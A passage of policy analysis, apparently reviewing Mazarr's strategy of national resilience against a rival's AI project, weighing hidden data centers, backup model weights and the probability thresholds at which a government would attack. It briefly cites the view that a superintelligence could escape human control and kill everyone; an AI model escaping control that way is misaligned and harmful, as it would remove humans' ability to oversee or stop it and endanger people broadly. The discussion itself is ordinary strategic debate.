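Resilience can make suspicion worse, though. Mazarr's measures include hiding parts of the AI industry, and a rival would expect a secret project to have hidden data centers. Keeping spare power equipment and copies of model weights at declared sites would give less protection but also cause less alarm.

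The main objection to both strategies is that a country might react too late. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog's review of the Rideout paper, argues that if AI can rapidly improve itself, riding out the transition may only postpone defeat. Mazarr expects progress to be too gradual and uneven for that, but he concedes that a single profound threshold could change everything. If resilience had even a 10 percent chance of failing, the government's threshold for attacking would fall back to about 21 percent, as in the earlier calculation, and the government would attack on the single warning after all.

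Resilience also offers little to people who expect superintelligence to escape human control and kill everyone, because they see stopping the project, wherever it is, as the only protection.

But a very sudden advance would be a problem for an attacker too, because the attacker would have to strike while the project still looked much like a harmless one.
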